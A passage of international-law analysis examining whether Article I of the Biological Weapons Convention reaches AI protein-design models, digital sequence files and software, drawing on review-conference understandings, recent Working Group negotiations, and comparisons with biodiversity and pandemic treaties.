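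In its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice declined to treat resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as a subsequent agreement because some parties, in particular Japan, had not supported them. A declaration that the BWC covers computer-made designs would have the same weakness if a few parties refused to join it.

The boldest additional understanding, agreed in 1996, is that hostile use of biological weapons is "effectively a violation" of Article I, even though the negotiators left a ban on use out of the article. The parties reasoned that nobody can use a weapon without first acquiring it, and Article I bans acquisition. Guthrie reports that in 2006 every party that expressed a view, except Iran, accepted that the treaty implicitly bans use. Iran, which had suffered chemical attacks by another party to the Geneva Protocol, wanted a formal amendment.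 The parties could agree on this understanding because the text already implied most of it. A similar statement about AI would need a similar basis in the text, for example in the word "develop".

### How far an old term can stretch

Even without a new declaration, an interpreter can sometimes give an old term its present meaning, which lawyers call evolutionary interpretation. The usual example is the International Court of Justice's 2009 judgment on the San Juan river. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate the river for purposes of commerce, and Nicaragua argued that this meant only trade in goods. The Court held that it also included carrying tourists. It reasoned that states that put a generic term into a treaty of very long duration must have expected the term's meaning to change.

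The same reasoning fits the BWC well. "Biological agents" and "toxins" are generic terms, and the treaty has unlimited duration, as the parties reaffirmed in 2011. An interpreter can therefore read these terms to include kinds of toxin that nobody had imagined in 1971.

A technology-neutral rule depends on what a thing is or does, not on how it was made, so it applies to new techniques without any change in the meaning of its words. The phrase "whatever their origin or method of production" makes the ban on toxins technology-neutral, and the parties' later statements do the same for agents.

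Both doctrines have limits, as the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons illustrates. The Court held that the general principles of humanitarian law apply to nuclear weapons, although most of those principles predate the bomb. But it declined to bring nuclear weapons under the old treaty bans on poison and poisoned weapons, even though radiation in a sense poisons people. It did so because states had understood those bans to cover weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate, not because the bans were older than nuclear weapons.

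Article I lists agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery. Evolutionary interpretation can broaden the meaning of each term, and technology neutrality makes the method of production irrelevant, but neither can add "software" or "information" to the list. Anyone arguing that Article I applies to a model or a design must show that it fits one of the listed terms, or that someone who uses it is already performing one of the banned acts.

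Some physical objects may also be hard to classify as biological agents. In a booklet on scientific trends relevant to the BWC, the Royal Society described possible inorganic materials that mimic biological function and so have a biological effect. It suggested that the parties consider the implications before such materials exist. A swarm of inorganic particles that attacked people's cells would be artificial and hostile, but calling it a "biological agent" would be a stretch. Applying the term to a design file would be even more of a stretch, because the file cannot harm anyone by itself.

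If no reading of Article I is broad enough, the parties can amend the treaty under Article XI. Amendment is slow and binds only the states that accept it. At the 2006 conference, Iran formally proposed adding a ban on use. The next conference, in 2011, only recalled that Iran had made the proposal.

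## What governments have said about AI under the treaty

At the ninth review conference, in December 2022, many delegations thought the 2016 wording on Article I was sufficient, while others wanted the text to mention particular scientific developments. The conference adopted no declaration, so it did not settle the matter. The delegations did not necessarily disagree about what the treaty covers, because a delegation could oppose naming AI on the grounds that the general wording already included it.

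AI has come up repeatedly in the Working Group since then, but statements about AI and biological weapons can mean three different things. An official may say that AI makes such weapons easier to develop, which is a claim about risk, not about what the treaty prohibits. A government may also say that the treaty bans weapons made with AI's help, which is a modest interpretation of Article I. Saying that an AI tool is itself a prohibited item would go much further.

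### The "technology-agnostic" debate

The Working Group discussed science and technology on 13 and 14 August 2025. Delegates were working from a "rolling text", an early draft of the group's recommendations. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), some delegates were uneasy that some paragraphs referred to particular technologies. They expected the text to become part of a conference decision, and they pointed out that science would advance and new areas of concern would emerge. Some asked for "technology-agnostic" language that would not become outdated.

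CBW Events does not name the delegates who used the phrase. It records that South Africa spoke for the African Group, that China spoke for itself, Brazil and Pakistan, and that Uganda had covered science in an earlier statement for the non-aligned states. Russia submitted the only working paper on the subject, about the principles for a proposed scientific advisory body. Delegations concerned mainly with security wanted scientific reviews to help them understand new threats, while those concerned mainly with development stressed the benefits of cooperation, and neither side criticised the other.

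The delegates asked for technology-agnostic recommendations, not for a technology-agnostic reading of Article I. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, connects the two by noting that many analysts think the treaty has continued to cover the life sciences because its definitions don't name particular technologies. The comparison is limited because Article I does list the kinds of item it bans. A recommendation that scientists adopt codes of conduct can apply to every technology without implying that any of them is a banned item. Asking for technology-agnostic language in 2025 therefore did not commit a delegation to a position on whether an AI model is a banned item.

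In February 2026 delegates also disagreed about whether to list the international organisations, such as the World Health Organization, that the scientific body might work with. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), some objected that no list could be exhaustive. Much the same worry led the parties in 2006 to drop the list of sciences from their declaration.

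The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary model for scientists' codes of conduct, have been even harder to agree on. The United States favoured endorsing them in 2022, but in December 2025 it refused to accept a paragraph that endorsed them and mentioned no other guidelines. By August 2026 it wanted to delete the sentence about them, Iran wanted to "take note" of them, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge", according to CBW Events. Since states have struggled to agree on a voluntary code, they would probably not find it easy to agree on a sentence about AI models either.

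### What the draft report contains

The science and technology section of the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (chair's draft, 1 October 2025) refers to "emerging and converging technologies" without naming AI. The phrase almost certainly includes AI design tools, because diplomats use "converging" for fields that are merging with biology, and the chair himself has spoken of the convergence of AI and biology.

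Most of the section would encourage states to monitor these technologies, tell each other about the risks and opportunities they see, and voluntarily use forecasting methods. The stated aim of the forecasting is early warning of "technologies which could be misused for purposes prohibited by the Convention". That wording fits badly with the idea that a technology might itself be prohibited, because a technology that "could be misused" presumably has proper uses, and the misuse is what is wrong.

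One paragraph goes a little further, covering national measures to "prohibit and prevent" the intentional "misuse of biology arising from emerging and converging technologies". The phrase "prohibit and prevent" comes from Article IV. A government could cite this paragraph to support regulating design tools, although under the draft states should also take national circumstances into account, which leaves them considerable freedom. Here too, the draft addresses the misuse of biology rather than possession of a model.

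The scientific advisory body may be the more important part of the package for AI. It would have an expert Reporting Committee and a Review Group open to all parties. In August 2026 delegates provisionally agreed that the Review Group would report to the parties every year and that temporary working groups could study particular topics. AI design tools would be an obvious topic. In February, some delegations had wanted only a review conference to be able to create these working groups, while others worried that this could mean waiting up to five years. The experts could explain what a design tool does and how much laboratory work its output still needs, but governments would still have to decide what that means under Article I.

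Work on the draft has moved slowly. In December 2025 delegates went through a 29-page version paragraph by paragraph, and after five days they had only just started page 21. They highlight text in green once they agree on it in a formal meeting and in yellow once they agree on it informally. About half the draft was green at the end of the December session. The support unit calculated that green and yellow text together made up 93.5 per cent of the draft by the end of August 2026, after the ninth session.

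This figure overstates how close the parties were. All the agreement is provisional, and a state can withdraw its acceptance of a paragraph if the report as a whole fails. On the first day of the August session, some delegations declined to confirm paragraphs they had accepted informally, and the chair asked what the point of sending people to informal consultations was. The hardest disputes that CBW Events described were about the role of consensus in the new bodies, the powers of the annual meeting of parties, trade sanctions, and who may pay into a cooperation fund. None of these is about AI, but the Working Group decides by consensus, so any of them could block the text on science.

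When the tenth session opened on 7 December 2026, delegates had five working days left to adopt the report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even if delegates adopt the report, the 2027 review conference must still decide what to do with it. The chair wants that conference to put some decisions into effect immediately. Otherwise they might have to wait until the next one in 2032, which is a very long delay given how quickly AI is changing.

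### Warnings about risk

The best-known statements about AI under the treaty are warnings. In his August 2026 remarks on AI-designed viruses, the chair, Ambassador Meyer, said that the convergence of AI and biology "is creating new security challenges" as well as important opportunities for science and medicine. He feared a gap between what these technologies can do and "our collective ability to understand their governance and prevent their misuse".

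UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the tenth session in a video message that the same tools that could bring breakthroughs are making biology's destructive capability "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He said the treaty was "being tested like never before" and urged delegates to agree on their report that week.

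Guterres said the treaty lacks a permanent body to assess science, a mechanism for cooperation and any way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). These are missing institutions rather than limits on the treaty's scope, so his complaint is compatible with the view that Article I is broad enough to cover AI but nobody can check whether states obey it.

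Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, had made a similar point a year earlier, calling existing global measures, including the treaty, "under-resourced and ill-equipped" for new threats. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, an article for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Khotcholava (2026) likewise argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks, along with threats to agriculture and materiel.

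None of these people was speaking for a party to the treaty. Meyer is Brazil's ambassador, but he made his remarks as chair. The warnings are therefore not evidence of how the parties interpret Article I, though they may well influence governments.

### AI as a monitor of the ban

The most prominent government proposal about AI and the treaty would use AI to monitor compliance, rather than prohibit AI under the treaty. In September 2025, President Trump promised the UN General Assembly that he would enforce the treaty's ban on biological weapons by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

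CBW Events raises two difficulties with a shared system of this kind. If governments trained it on classified information, some of it might leak. And states might not trust an accusation based on the system's output, since it is usually impossible to see how an AI system reached its conclusion. The United States has also been cautious about verification in Geneva. In August 2026 its delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft's passage on verification.

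Research institutes have suggested more modest uses. SIPRI (2026) says AI could help oversee laboratories and production, control exports and improve states' reports. In recommendations published by UNIDIR (2026), a panellist proposed that the Working Group try a digital exercise in which AI would search public sources and trade data for signs of a simulated violation.

The same set of recommendations, which comes from an expert and not a government, proposes treating "compute", the processing power that AI needs, as a form of assistance under Article X, which promotes the exchange of equipment for peaceful purposes. Article I also uses the word "equipment", so somebody could argue that its ban covers computing power too. That argument would be weak on its own, because Article I's test for equipment is narrow.

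### Weapons made with AI's help

In December 2025 Meyer told the Working Group that the treaty exists to stop weapons based on disease, "whether conceived with old tools or with new ones". He did not mention AI in that sentence, but an AI model is plainly a new tool. The parties' declarations already cover most of this, which may be why delegations spend so little time on it.

That same month, however, Iran argued during a discussion of converging sciences that new biological developments with a significant chemical aspect should fall outside the BWC because they belong under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If that rule applied to Article I, a government could argue that the BWC doesn't cover an AI-designed toxin because a toxin is a chemical.

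The text of Article I counts against this, since it expressly names toxins. CBW Events objects that if parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention reasoned the same way, a weapon with both biological and chemical aspects would escape both bans. The delegates were discussing a report on scientific developments, so Iran may have meant only that the BWC's reviews should leave chemistry to others. Even so, its statement is the most direct challenge to the BWC's scope in the accounts of these sessions, and design tools make it more relevant because they work across the boundary between biology and chemistry.

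In February 2026 the United States proposed that future talks on verification concentrate on the ban in Article I and on Article II, which requires states to destroy their existing stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes. Many delegations objected, some because they also wanted to verify the promises of cooperation in Article X. In August negotiators found compromise wording for part of this text, drawing on Article I's prohibitions.

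If the parties ever verify compliance with Article I, inspectors will need to know whether to look for AI models or design files. Delegates have mostly had physical things in mind. When they discussed in August 2025 what a verification system might examine, they agreed to some extent on laboratories and production facilities, and also mentioned pathogen collections.

### Whether any state has called an AI tool prohibited

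No state makes this claim in CBW Events' accounts of the August 2025 debate on science or the August 2026 session. Guthrie came closest in a February 2026 background note, where he described the general-purpose criterion as a rule that "everything relevant to the Convention is prohibited unless held for a permitted purpose". He concluded that the prohibitions reach "materials and technologies far beyond" what people would normally call a weapon.

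By that description, a protein model on a weapons programme's server would be prohibited. But Guthrie's version, like Barry de Vries's, extends the test of justification beyond agents and toxins. Guthrie is also an observer and does not speak for a government. In the same note, CBW Events says diplomats rarely mention the criterion directly, although analysts regard it as the key to understanding compliance.

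The meeting reports can't prove that no government has ever made the claim, because they are summaries and often leave out who said what. Governments set out detailed positions in working papers. On science and technology, CBW Events lists papers by the United States, Britain, Russia and Iran from August 2023, another by Britain from August 2024 and one by the European Union from December 2024. A sentence about the status of software in a national paper might not appear in a two-page summary of the day's debate.

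A government that held this view might also have had ordinary reasons not to press it. The 2022 conference gave the Working Group seven topics, from cooperation to finance, and the interpretation of Article I is not one of them. A delegation could have raised the issue under compliance, which is one of the seven, but the talks on that topic have mostly been about setting up another group to discuss compliance.

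If a single state had asked to describe AI models as prohibited equipment, its request would probably not appear in the draft, because of how the negotiations have been run. Since December 2025, following a suggestion by Canada, the chair has rejected amendments that only one delegation supports. Delegates have also dropped paragraphs they could not agree on, a practice that CBW Events calls "consensus by deletion".

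Trade concerns probably also discourage the parties from classifying some design tools as weapons equipment. Importing countries have complained for decades that exporters deny them licences for biological technology with peaceful uses, and exporters insist on their right to decide. Such a classification would give exporters a new reason to withhold tools that also help people develop medicines, so countries that want more access to biotechnology would have good reason to resist it.

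The parties' silence on whether the treaty covers AI tools has little legal significance. They have not agreed either way on whether the tools are prohibited items, so a lawyer who argues that they are must rely on the text of Article I without the support of a later agreement. Nor can the silence readily count as acceptance that the tools are allowed, because governments had little to react to in these debates. That would change if a party proposed a sentence about AI models at the 2027 review conference, because the others would then have to decide whether to object.

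## Whether a digital sequence or design is a biological agent

Governments have not agreed whether the ban covers data, so anyone who argues that it does has to start from the words "biological agents, or toxins" in the first limb of Article I. The best version of the argument relies on the parties' agreement, dating from 1996, that those words include components:

1. Article I covers biological agents and toxins, and also their components.
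2. The genetic material of a dangerous virus or bacterium is one of its components.
3. A sequence file specifies that genetic material, and a laboratory can make the material from the file.
4. The file is therefore a component too, and Article I bans it if its holder has no peaceful purpose for it.

### From a molecule to a file

The claim that genetic material is a component is strong for viruses, since a virus is little more than DNA or RNA in a protein coat. Negotiators have also used the word this way. The *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999), from the failed BWC verification talks, includes a proposed definition of vaccines that mentions "components obtained from organisms, including inactivated toxins and nucleic acids" (DNA and RNA).

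Toxins are harder to classify because a protein toxin contains no DNA, so its gene is a component of the organism that makes it, not of the toxin itself. British anti-terrorism law avoids this problem by stating that a reference to a listed toxin includes any nucleic acid sequence coding for it. The BWC has no such provision, and the status of a toxin gene alone in a test tube is unclear.

The argument is weakest at its last step, from the molecule to the file. A virus contains proteins and genetic material, but a file describing them is not part of the virus. Similarly, a drawing of an engine part is not an engine part, even if a workshop can make the part from the drawing.

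A defender of the argument can reply that DNA is a special case. An engineering drawing leaves the machinist with many decisions, while a sequence leaves a DNA synthesiser with almost none, and the order of the letters is most of what matters about the molecule. This is the best point in favour of covering data, but it makes a file's legal status depend on which machines are available. The same file would be a component in a country with synthesis companies and only a description in a country without them. The reasoning also has no obvious limit, because a machine can work equally well from a sequence typed in from a printed journal.

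AI-made designs are also hard to classify as components, because a component must be part of something. A component can exist before the whole does, so DNA for a virus that nobody has yet grown can reasonably count as a component of that virus. But a new design describes part of an agent that has never existed and may never work, since many AI-generated designs fail.

States have disagreed about whether even some living things are biological agents. *The INTENT Framework*, a paper by Bijl, Cürük and Ding on how to apply the treaty's definition, describes Cuba's 1996 accusation that the United States had spread a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. At the BWC meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands took the position that the treaty does not cover insects. If governments can doubt that a crop-eating insect is a biological agent, the argument that a digital sequence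 or design is one will need considerable support from the rest of the treaty.

### Quantities, stockpiles and destruction

Most of the words surrounding "biological agents" suggest physical things. Under Article I, a state's holdings are judged by their types and quantities, and a file has no quantity in the relevant sense. Copying a file changes very little, while adding a gram of anthrax to a stock makes it more dangerous and harder to justify.

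Without quantities, the test could apply only to the type of sequence, and almost every dangerous genome has some peaceful use, such as designing a vaccine or a diagnostic test. Whether a file was lawful would then depend almost entirely on what its holder intended. That would work if the test required a genuine peaceful purpose, but not under a "minimalist" interpretation, in which any peaceful justification, however minor, takes a material outside Article I. The treaty could then prohibit hardly any sequence. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes this interpretation and rejects it, partly because states in practice weigh the benefits of risky research against its dangers.

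The verbs in Article I are more mixed evidence. "Stockpile" suggests building up a supply, which makes little sense for something anyone can copy for free. But a government can "acquire" or "retain" a file, and "develop" suits a design at least as well as it suits a germ. One proposal in the 1999 draft defines "production" more narrowly, as cultivating agents that replicate or synthesising those that do not, which would exclude copying a file. Another would have applied the ban to "materials containing" agents or toxins. These proposals are evidence of what delegations had in mind, but not of an agreed meaning. They are mostly in square brackets, which mark disagreement, and the BWC Ad Hoc Group recorded one view that defining the terms of Article I at all would improperly amend the treaty.

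Under Article II, each party had nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy its existing stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes, with safety precautions to protect people and the environment. Deleting a file requires no such precautions, unlike incinerating anthrax. A weapons laboratory can also remove a culture from the weapons programme by giving it to a vaccine institute, but if it sends the institute a file, it still has the original.

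Despite these points, the duty could still apply to data. A government can delete its files, and it could hide a vial about as easily as a memory stick. So Article II shows that the drafters were thinking of physical stocks, but not that they excluded everything else.

Information has come up at review conferences as a separate subject. In 2011 Britain proposed that national measures should include oversight of "relevant people, materials, knowledge and information", according to the proposals collected at the BWC Seventh Review Conference. Britain evidently thought that information could contribute to a weapon, but it listed information separately from materials.

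### How far the case for synthetic DNA goes

The chapter by Alexanian and colleagues makes the most thorough argument that the treaty covers synthetic nucleic acids, DNA and RNA that a company or machine builds to order. It recommends that states require screening of DNA orders. Two of its four authors work for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which offers a free tool for such screening.

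Article I applies whatever the "origin or method of production", and the paper argues that this phrase describes agents as well as toxins. Since the text does not limit how somebody might develop or acquire an agent, the paper concludes that the article covers agents made with synthetic DNA. It adds that leaving them out would defeat the preamble's aim of excluding biological weapons completely.

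The parties have since agreed on statements about new science and components at their review conferences. In 2012 they also agreed by consensus to support beneficial uses of gene synthesis while keeping its use "fully consistent with the peaceful object and purpose of the Convention".

The paper next argues from evolutionary interpretation. Drawing on the International Law Commission, it lists three situations in which a term's meaning should follow later developments: the concept implies technical change, it commits the parties to progressive development, or it is so general that it must take account of changing circumstances. The paper says all three "clearly apply" to the phrase about biological agents. The third does, but it is hard to see how the name of a category commits anyone to progressive development, as the second requires. The paper also appeals to the principle that international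 law is technology-neutral.

Finally, they look at what states do. Every country that they knew to have DNA synthesis companies includes nucleic acids in its export controls. A 2022 UN review found that 40 per cent of UN members have export lists for biological materials, so up to that share of the BWC's parties may control synthetic DNA. Domestic controls mention nucleic acids much less often. They think this gap is unjustified, but a skeptic of their interpretation could treat it as evidence that many states do not regard DNA as an agent.

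The argument is convincing for agents made with synthetic DNA. But the chapter defines "synthetic agents" as agents made from or altered using synthetic nucleic acids, then moves rather quickly to the nucleic acids themselves. The parties' agreement on components mostly justifies that step, at least for the genetic material of viruses and bacteria, though the chapter quotes the agreement without discussing the word "components" much.

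Alexanian and colleagues propose controls on synthetic nucleic acids, but nothing in their proposal would restrict who may hold the digital sequences used to make them. They describe synthesis as a process that produces nucleic acids "from digital sequence data", which treats the data as an input. Under the wording they suggest for the next review conference, states would require screening by those who develop, produce, transfer or stockpile "synthetic nucleic acids". Screening involves reading the sequence, but the company reads it to decide whether to make the DNA. They would also put their wording under Articles IV and X, which deal with national measures and peaceful cooperation, and not under Article I.

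Their reasoning would be difficult to extend to data. The phrase about method of production means that an agent's status does not depend on how it was made, not that the instructions for making an agent are themselves an agent. The export practice they cite concerns DNA. Only the appeal to the treaty's purpose would apply equally to a design file, and an interpreter cannot use purpose alone to add a new kind of object to the list.

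Bijl and colleagues argue that the treaty covers AI-designed pathogens because such pathogens "still use biological agents" and because purpose, not technology, decides whether they are weapons. This is right once somebody has made the pathogen, but the argument has a similar limit, because it does not show whether the treaty covers a design that nobody has made. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, treats that limit as a real problem, arguing that people can now move sensitive capabilities as digital information, including sequence data, faster than the treaty's language can accommodate.

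### The same data under other rules

Governments that control dangerous DNA usually deal with information separately. Most of the export lists in the chapter use the same wording, covering any "genetic element that codes for" a listed toxin or for certain genes of listed organisms. The European Union's list puts this entry under the code letter for materials and gives software and technology their own letters. China's regulation likewise names biological agents separately from "related equipment and technologies."

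The British anti-terrorism law refers to a "nucleic acid sequence", which could mean either a physical molecule or a string of letters on a screen. The same provision describes what happens when the sequence is "inserted into any other living organism", which suggests a physical molecule, because a digital file cannot be inserted into an organism.

International rules restrict access to large fragments of the smallpox virus's DNA, but scientists published its sequence in the 1990s and anyone can read it.

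The longest dispute about the status of sequence data has taken place under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that gives states rights over their genetic resources and a share of the benefits from using them. The treaty defines genetic resources as genetic "material" of actual or potential value. Once companies could work from downloaded sequences without handling a plant or microbe, the parties had to consider whether a sequence was a genetic resource, and they formally took up the issue in 2016. Many developing countries wanted the treaty to cover sequence data, because otherwise companies could profit from their biodiversity without sharing the benefits. Several countries with large biotechnology industries argued that the definition excluded the data because information is not material.

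The parties agreed on payment without agreeing on that point. In December 2022 they decided that users of digital sequence information should share the benefits, and in November 2024 they adopted detailed rules for a separate mechanism, including the Cali Fund. The indicative contribution is 1 per cent of a company's profit or 0.1 per cent of its revenue. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision submitted by the president at the October 2026 conference in Yerevan, describes the approach as "without prejudice" to national rules on access. It also invites views on what "direct and indirect use" of sequence information means and sets up another working group. Countries approved all the major texts in Yerevan, but the fund was still nearly empty two years after they had agreed to create it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17*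 (2026).

Pandemic negotiators also name sequence data separately from pathogens. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) describes a planned system for sharing pathogens "and their genetic sequence data", which member states hope to complete by May 2027. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that African countries and the European Union have proposed rival models, which differ on where to keep pathogen materials and data and how to bring sequence information into the system. Negotiators would not need the second term if everyone understood "pathogen" to include its sequence.

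None of this can prove what the BWC means. Under the Vienna Convention, an interpreter takes account of other relevant rules that apply between a treaty's parties. But the biodiversity treaty does not deal with weapons, and the United States, a party to the BWC, has never joined it. A developing country could also gain money if the biodiversity talks in Yerevan treat a sequence as genetic material, but face new trade restrictions if the BWC talks in Geneva treat it as a biological agent. A government could therefore take opposite positions in the two talks without being inconsistent.

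The comparison is evidence of how diplomats use words. When they want to cover sequence data, they name it explicitly or argue for years about whether existing wording already covers it. That makes it harder to claim that "biological agents" ordinarily includes data. But the absence of such wording from the BWC is weak evidence of what its drafters wanted. Scientists did not publish the first complete DNA genome, that of the phage ΦX174, until 1977, so the drafters had no genome files to include or exclude in 1971.

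### One virus at four stages

Suppose a government laboratory wants to make a weapon from a dangerous virus. It downloads the virus's genome from a public database, uses an AI design tool to produce an altered version, and saves the result as a new file. It then sends the file to a company to order the DNA, which arrives some weeks later. The laboratory has a hostile purpose from the beginning, so the question at each stage is whether it holds something that the first limb covers.

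| What counts as an agent or component | When the first limb first applies |
|---|---|
| Only whole organisms and toxins | After all four stages, when the laboratory grows the virus |
| Physical components as well | The finished DNA |
| New designs as well, as "artificially created" agents | The AI-made design |
| All sequence data | The published genome, once the laboratory downloads it |

The narrowest of these readings is hard to reconcile with what the parties agreed about components in 1996. The reading that includes physical components is probably the best, because it fits both that agreement and the ordinary meaning of the words.

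If the first limb covers an AI-made design, it also covers a downloaded copy of a published genome. The genome is general scientific knowledge, whereas the laboratory created the design for a weapon, but this difference doesn't justify covering only the design. The parties' phrase "artificially created" may seem to support that distinction, but it describes agents and toxins, so it applies to the design only if the design is already one of them. If information could be a component at all, the case for including the published genome would be stronger, because it describes a virus that exists and is known to cause disease.

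Under the second reading, ordering the DNA changes nothing, because the laboratory still has none. Once the company has made the DNA, a prohibited object probably exists, even if the company knows nothing of the plan. The company's ignorance does not excuse the government, which had the DNA made for its own purpose and acquires it on delivery at the latest. The government may have breached the treaty earlier if designing the virus or ordering the DNA counts as developing a weapon, but that depends on the meaning of "develop" in Article I, not on whether the file is a biological agent.

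### Public genome databases

An obvious objection to treating sequences as agents is that every public genome database would then be a store of biological agents. Public institutes in the United States, Europe and Japan run very large databases that include the genomes of many dangerous pathogens, and their scientists add to them every day. If sequences were agents, these countries would have been stockpiling biological agents in breach of the treaty for decades, which is absurd.

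At least as far as breaches of Article I are concerned, the purpose test would protect sequence databases even if sequences counted as biological agents. Culture collections lawfully hold living anthrax and plague bacteria, which are certainly biological agents, because researchers need them. A database serves the same peaceful purposes with less danger. A student who downloaded a genome for a thesis would also be acting lawfully, and only somebody who obtained the file for a weapon would be holding it unlawfully.

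It does not address one consequence of calling a sequence an agent. In 2006 the parties called for measures to ensure that agents and toxins relevant to the treaty are "protected and safeguarded", including by controlling access to them, and they made no exception for agents held for peaceful purposes. A culture collection can comply by locking its freezers and checking who its customers are, but a public sequence database exists to give everyone access. If sequences were agents, the parties would have been calling for restrictions on these databases since 2006, and there is little sign that they meant this. The same governments are now negotiating in the WHO for "rapid, transparent sharing" of pathogen sequences.

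A defender who limited the claim to unpublished or especially dangerous sequences would be proposing a new rule rather than interpreting Article I, which does not distinguish between secret and published agents and has no list of especially dangerous ones. Either limit might still be sensible policy, and some databases may well need tighter access.

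## Whether software is a weapon, equipment or means of delivery

A program that is not a biological agent could still fall under the second limb of Article I if it is a weapon, equipment or means of delivery and is designed to use a prohibited agent or toxin. The second condition excludes most of the AI tools that worry biosecurity experts.

### Three nouns in five languages

The Convention does not define "weapons", "equipment" or "means of delivery". In ordinary English, a weapon is something used to injure or kill. Barry de Vries, writing for the Lieber Institute, explains that a biological weapon generally consists of an agent and a delivery mechanism. Article I deals with agents separately, so "weapons" in its second part most naturally means the munition, such as a bomb or shell made to hold an agent. The French *armes*, the Spanish *armas* and their Russian and Chinese counterparts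 are also ordinary words. A protein model on a server injures nobody, so calling it a weapon is a loose use of the word.

A "means of delivery" can be an animal as well as a missile, an aircraft or a sprayer. The French and Spanish texts use *vecteurs* and *vectores*, which can mean either things that carry a warhead or animals that carry a disease. In the unfinished declaration of 2001, delegates had agreed to add that the ban on delivery devices includes "transmission by means of vectors of biological origin", an extension that Pearson and Sims single out as new. But a means of delivery has to carry the agent to its victims, and software does not, although it may steer the aircraft that does.

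Of the three terms, "equipment" is the easiest to read as including software. It means the things needed for a task, and a modern laboratory needs programs. But someone listing a laboratory's equipment would probably include the machines and not the software that runs on them. The Russian *oborudovanie* and the Chinese *shebei* suggest machinery more strongly, while the French *équipement* is about as vague as the English. Officials who want to control software also tend to name it explicitly, as the European Union does in its export control list.

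Against this, "equipment" is a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration, so its meaning can expand over time. Machines that ran on clockwork and switches in 1971 now depend on code, and a sprayer's timer should still count as equipment when a chip replaces its clockwork. Software that forms part of a machine is therefore equipment on any sensible reading. Stand-alone programs are a harder case, and the parties have never agreed on whether they count. Even Pearson and Sims, who in 2002 wanted the parties to declare that bioinformatics was "covered", proposed adding it to the paragraph on new science rather than the one on equipment.

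### What "designed to use" requires

A biological design tool helps people create an agent, much as a gunsmith's lathe helps people make guns. Neither is designed to use what it helps make, and any use of the agent comes later, if at all.

The clause refers to use "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", which suggests an attack, although scientists also "use" a bacterium when they grow or study it. The French text has *emploi*, the word that the French version of the Geneva Protocol uses for employing gas and bacteria in war. Article IX also shows that the drafters distinguished production from use.

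This narrow reading matters mainly before any toxin exists, because the first part of Article I covers the toxin itself. At that stage, "develop" may apply to what the tool's users are doing.

The second limb can apply when no agent exists. An empty bomb built to hold anthrax is designed to use anthrax, even if its owner has not grown any. So the absence of an agent does not exclude software that otherwise qualifies as a weapon, equipment or means of delivery.

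Comparing the convention's language versions makes the word "designed" harder to interpret. The Chinese text, like the English, refers to design, but the French *destinés à*, the Spanish *destinados a* and the Russian *prednaznachennykh dlya* all mean something closer to "intended for". Under the French wording, one could argue that a farm sprayer designed for crops becomes prohibited when a weapons programme sets it aside for an attack.

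The English phrase "designed to" can also mean "meant to", which partly resolves the difference between the texts. The reading that best fits all five is that somebody must have made or adapted the item for hostile use, since such an item is both designed and intended for it. The broader reading, which requires only that the item be intended for hostile use, is supported by the treaty's purpose and can't be ruled out. It would matter for an ordinary program that a government acquires to plan an attack, but it would not cover a protein model, because intending a model to create a toxin is different from intending it to disperse one.

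### Four programs

The first example is a general protein-design model that a university trained for medical research and published. It falls outside the second limb because its makers had no hostile purpose and the model does not use agents. This remains true if a weapons programme downloads a copy, because downloading the model does not change the purpose for which its makers designed it.

Suppose the programme's scientists fine-tune their copy, meaning that they train it further on data they have chosen, to make it better at proposing toxins for a weapon. The second limb probably does not cover the tuned model, because the model still creates designs and does not use agents. A fermenter that the programme built to grow its bacteria would have the same status. The word "such" does not change this, because it identifies the agents and not the equipment. The tuned model does have a hostile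 purpose, and it would be prohibited if purpose were the only test. It seems perverse that the treaty should not ban a tool made only for creating biological weapons, but the scientists' work on the model may well be unlawful for another reason.

The third program controls a spraying device that a government has built to release a biological agent. The device is plainly equipment designed to use an agent, and the software is part of it, as the pump is. It is less certain that a spare copy on a disk counts as equipment. The parties' agreement that Article I includes "components" refers to agents and toxins, not equipment. Still, most people would call a spare fuse for a bomb military equipment, and a government that kept the control software next to an unfinished sprayer would have difficulty arguing that the software was not equipment.

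That conclusion depends on what the code was written for. If the government had copied an ordinary farm sprayer's control program unchanged, the finished weapon would be prohibited, but farmers' identical copies of the program would not. The same would be true if the government connected a general-purpose AI agent to the device. The assembled system would be designed to use a biological agent, even though the AI model inside it was not.

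Dispersal-planning software is the most difficult of the four to classify. Emergency services use such programs to predict where smoke or a chemical leak will drift, and a weapons programme could write its own version to plan attacks. Unlike a design tool, that version would concern the use of an agent rather than its creation. But the person using the agent would consult the program much as a gunner consults printed firing tables, and people would not normally say that the tables are designed to use shells.

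If the program sends its results straight to the spraying device, it is control software and the second limb covers it. If it only displays a map, the English wording fits badly, and the French wording, "intended for the employment of", fits somewhat better. The drafting history counts slightly against coverage, because the negotiators dropped the word "facilitate" in August 1971, and that word describes a planning program very well. Under the English wording, the clause does not cover the standard version that emergency services use, no matter who has it.

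### The comparison with cyber weapons

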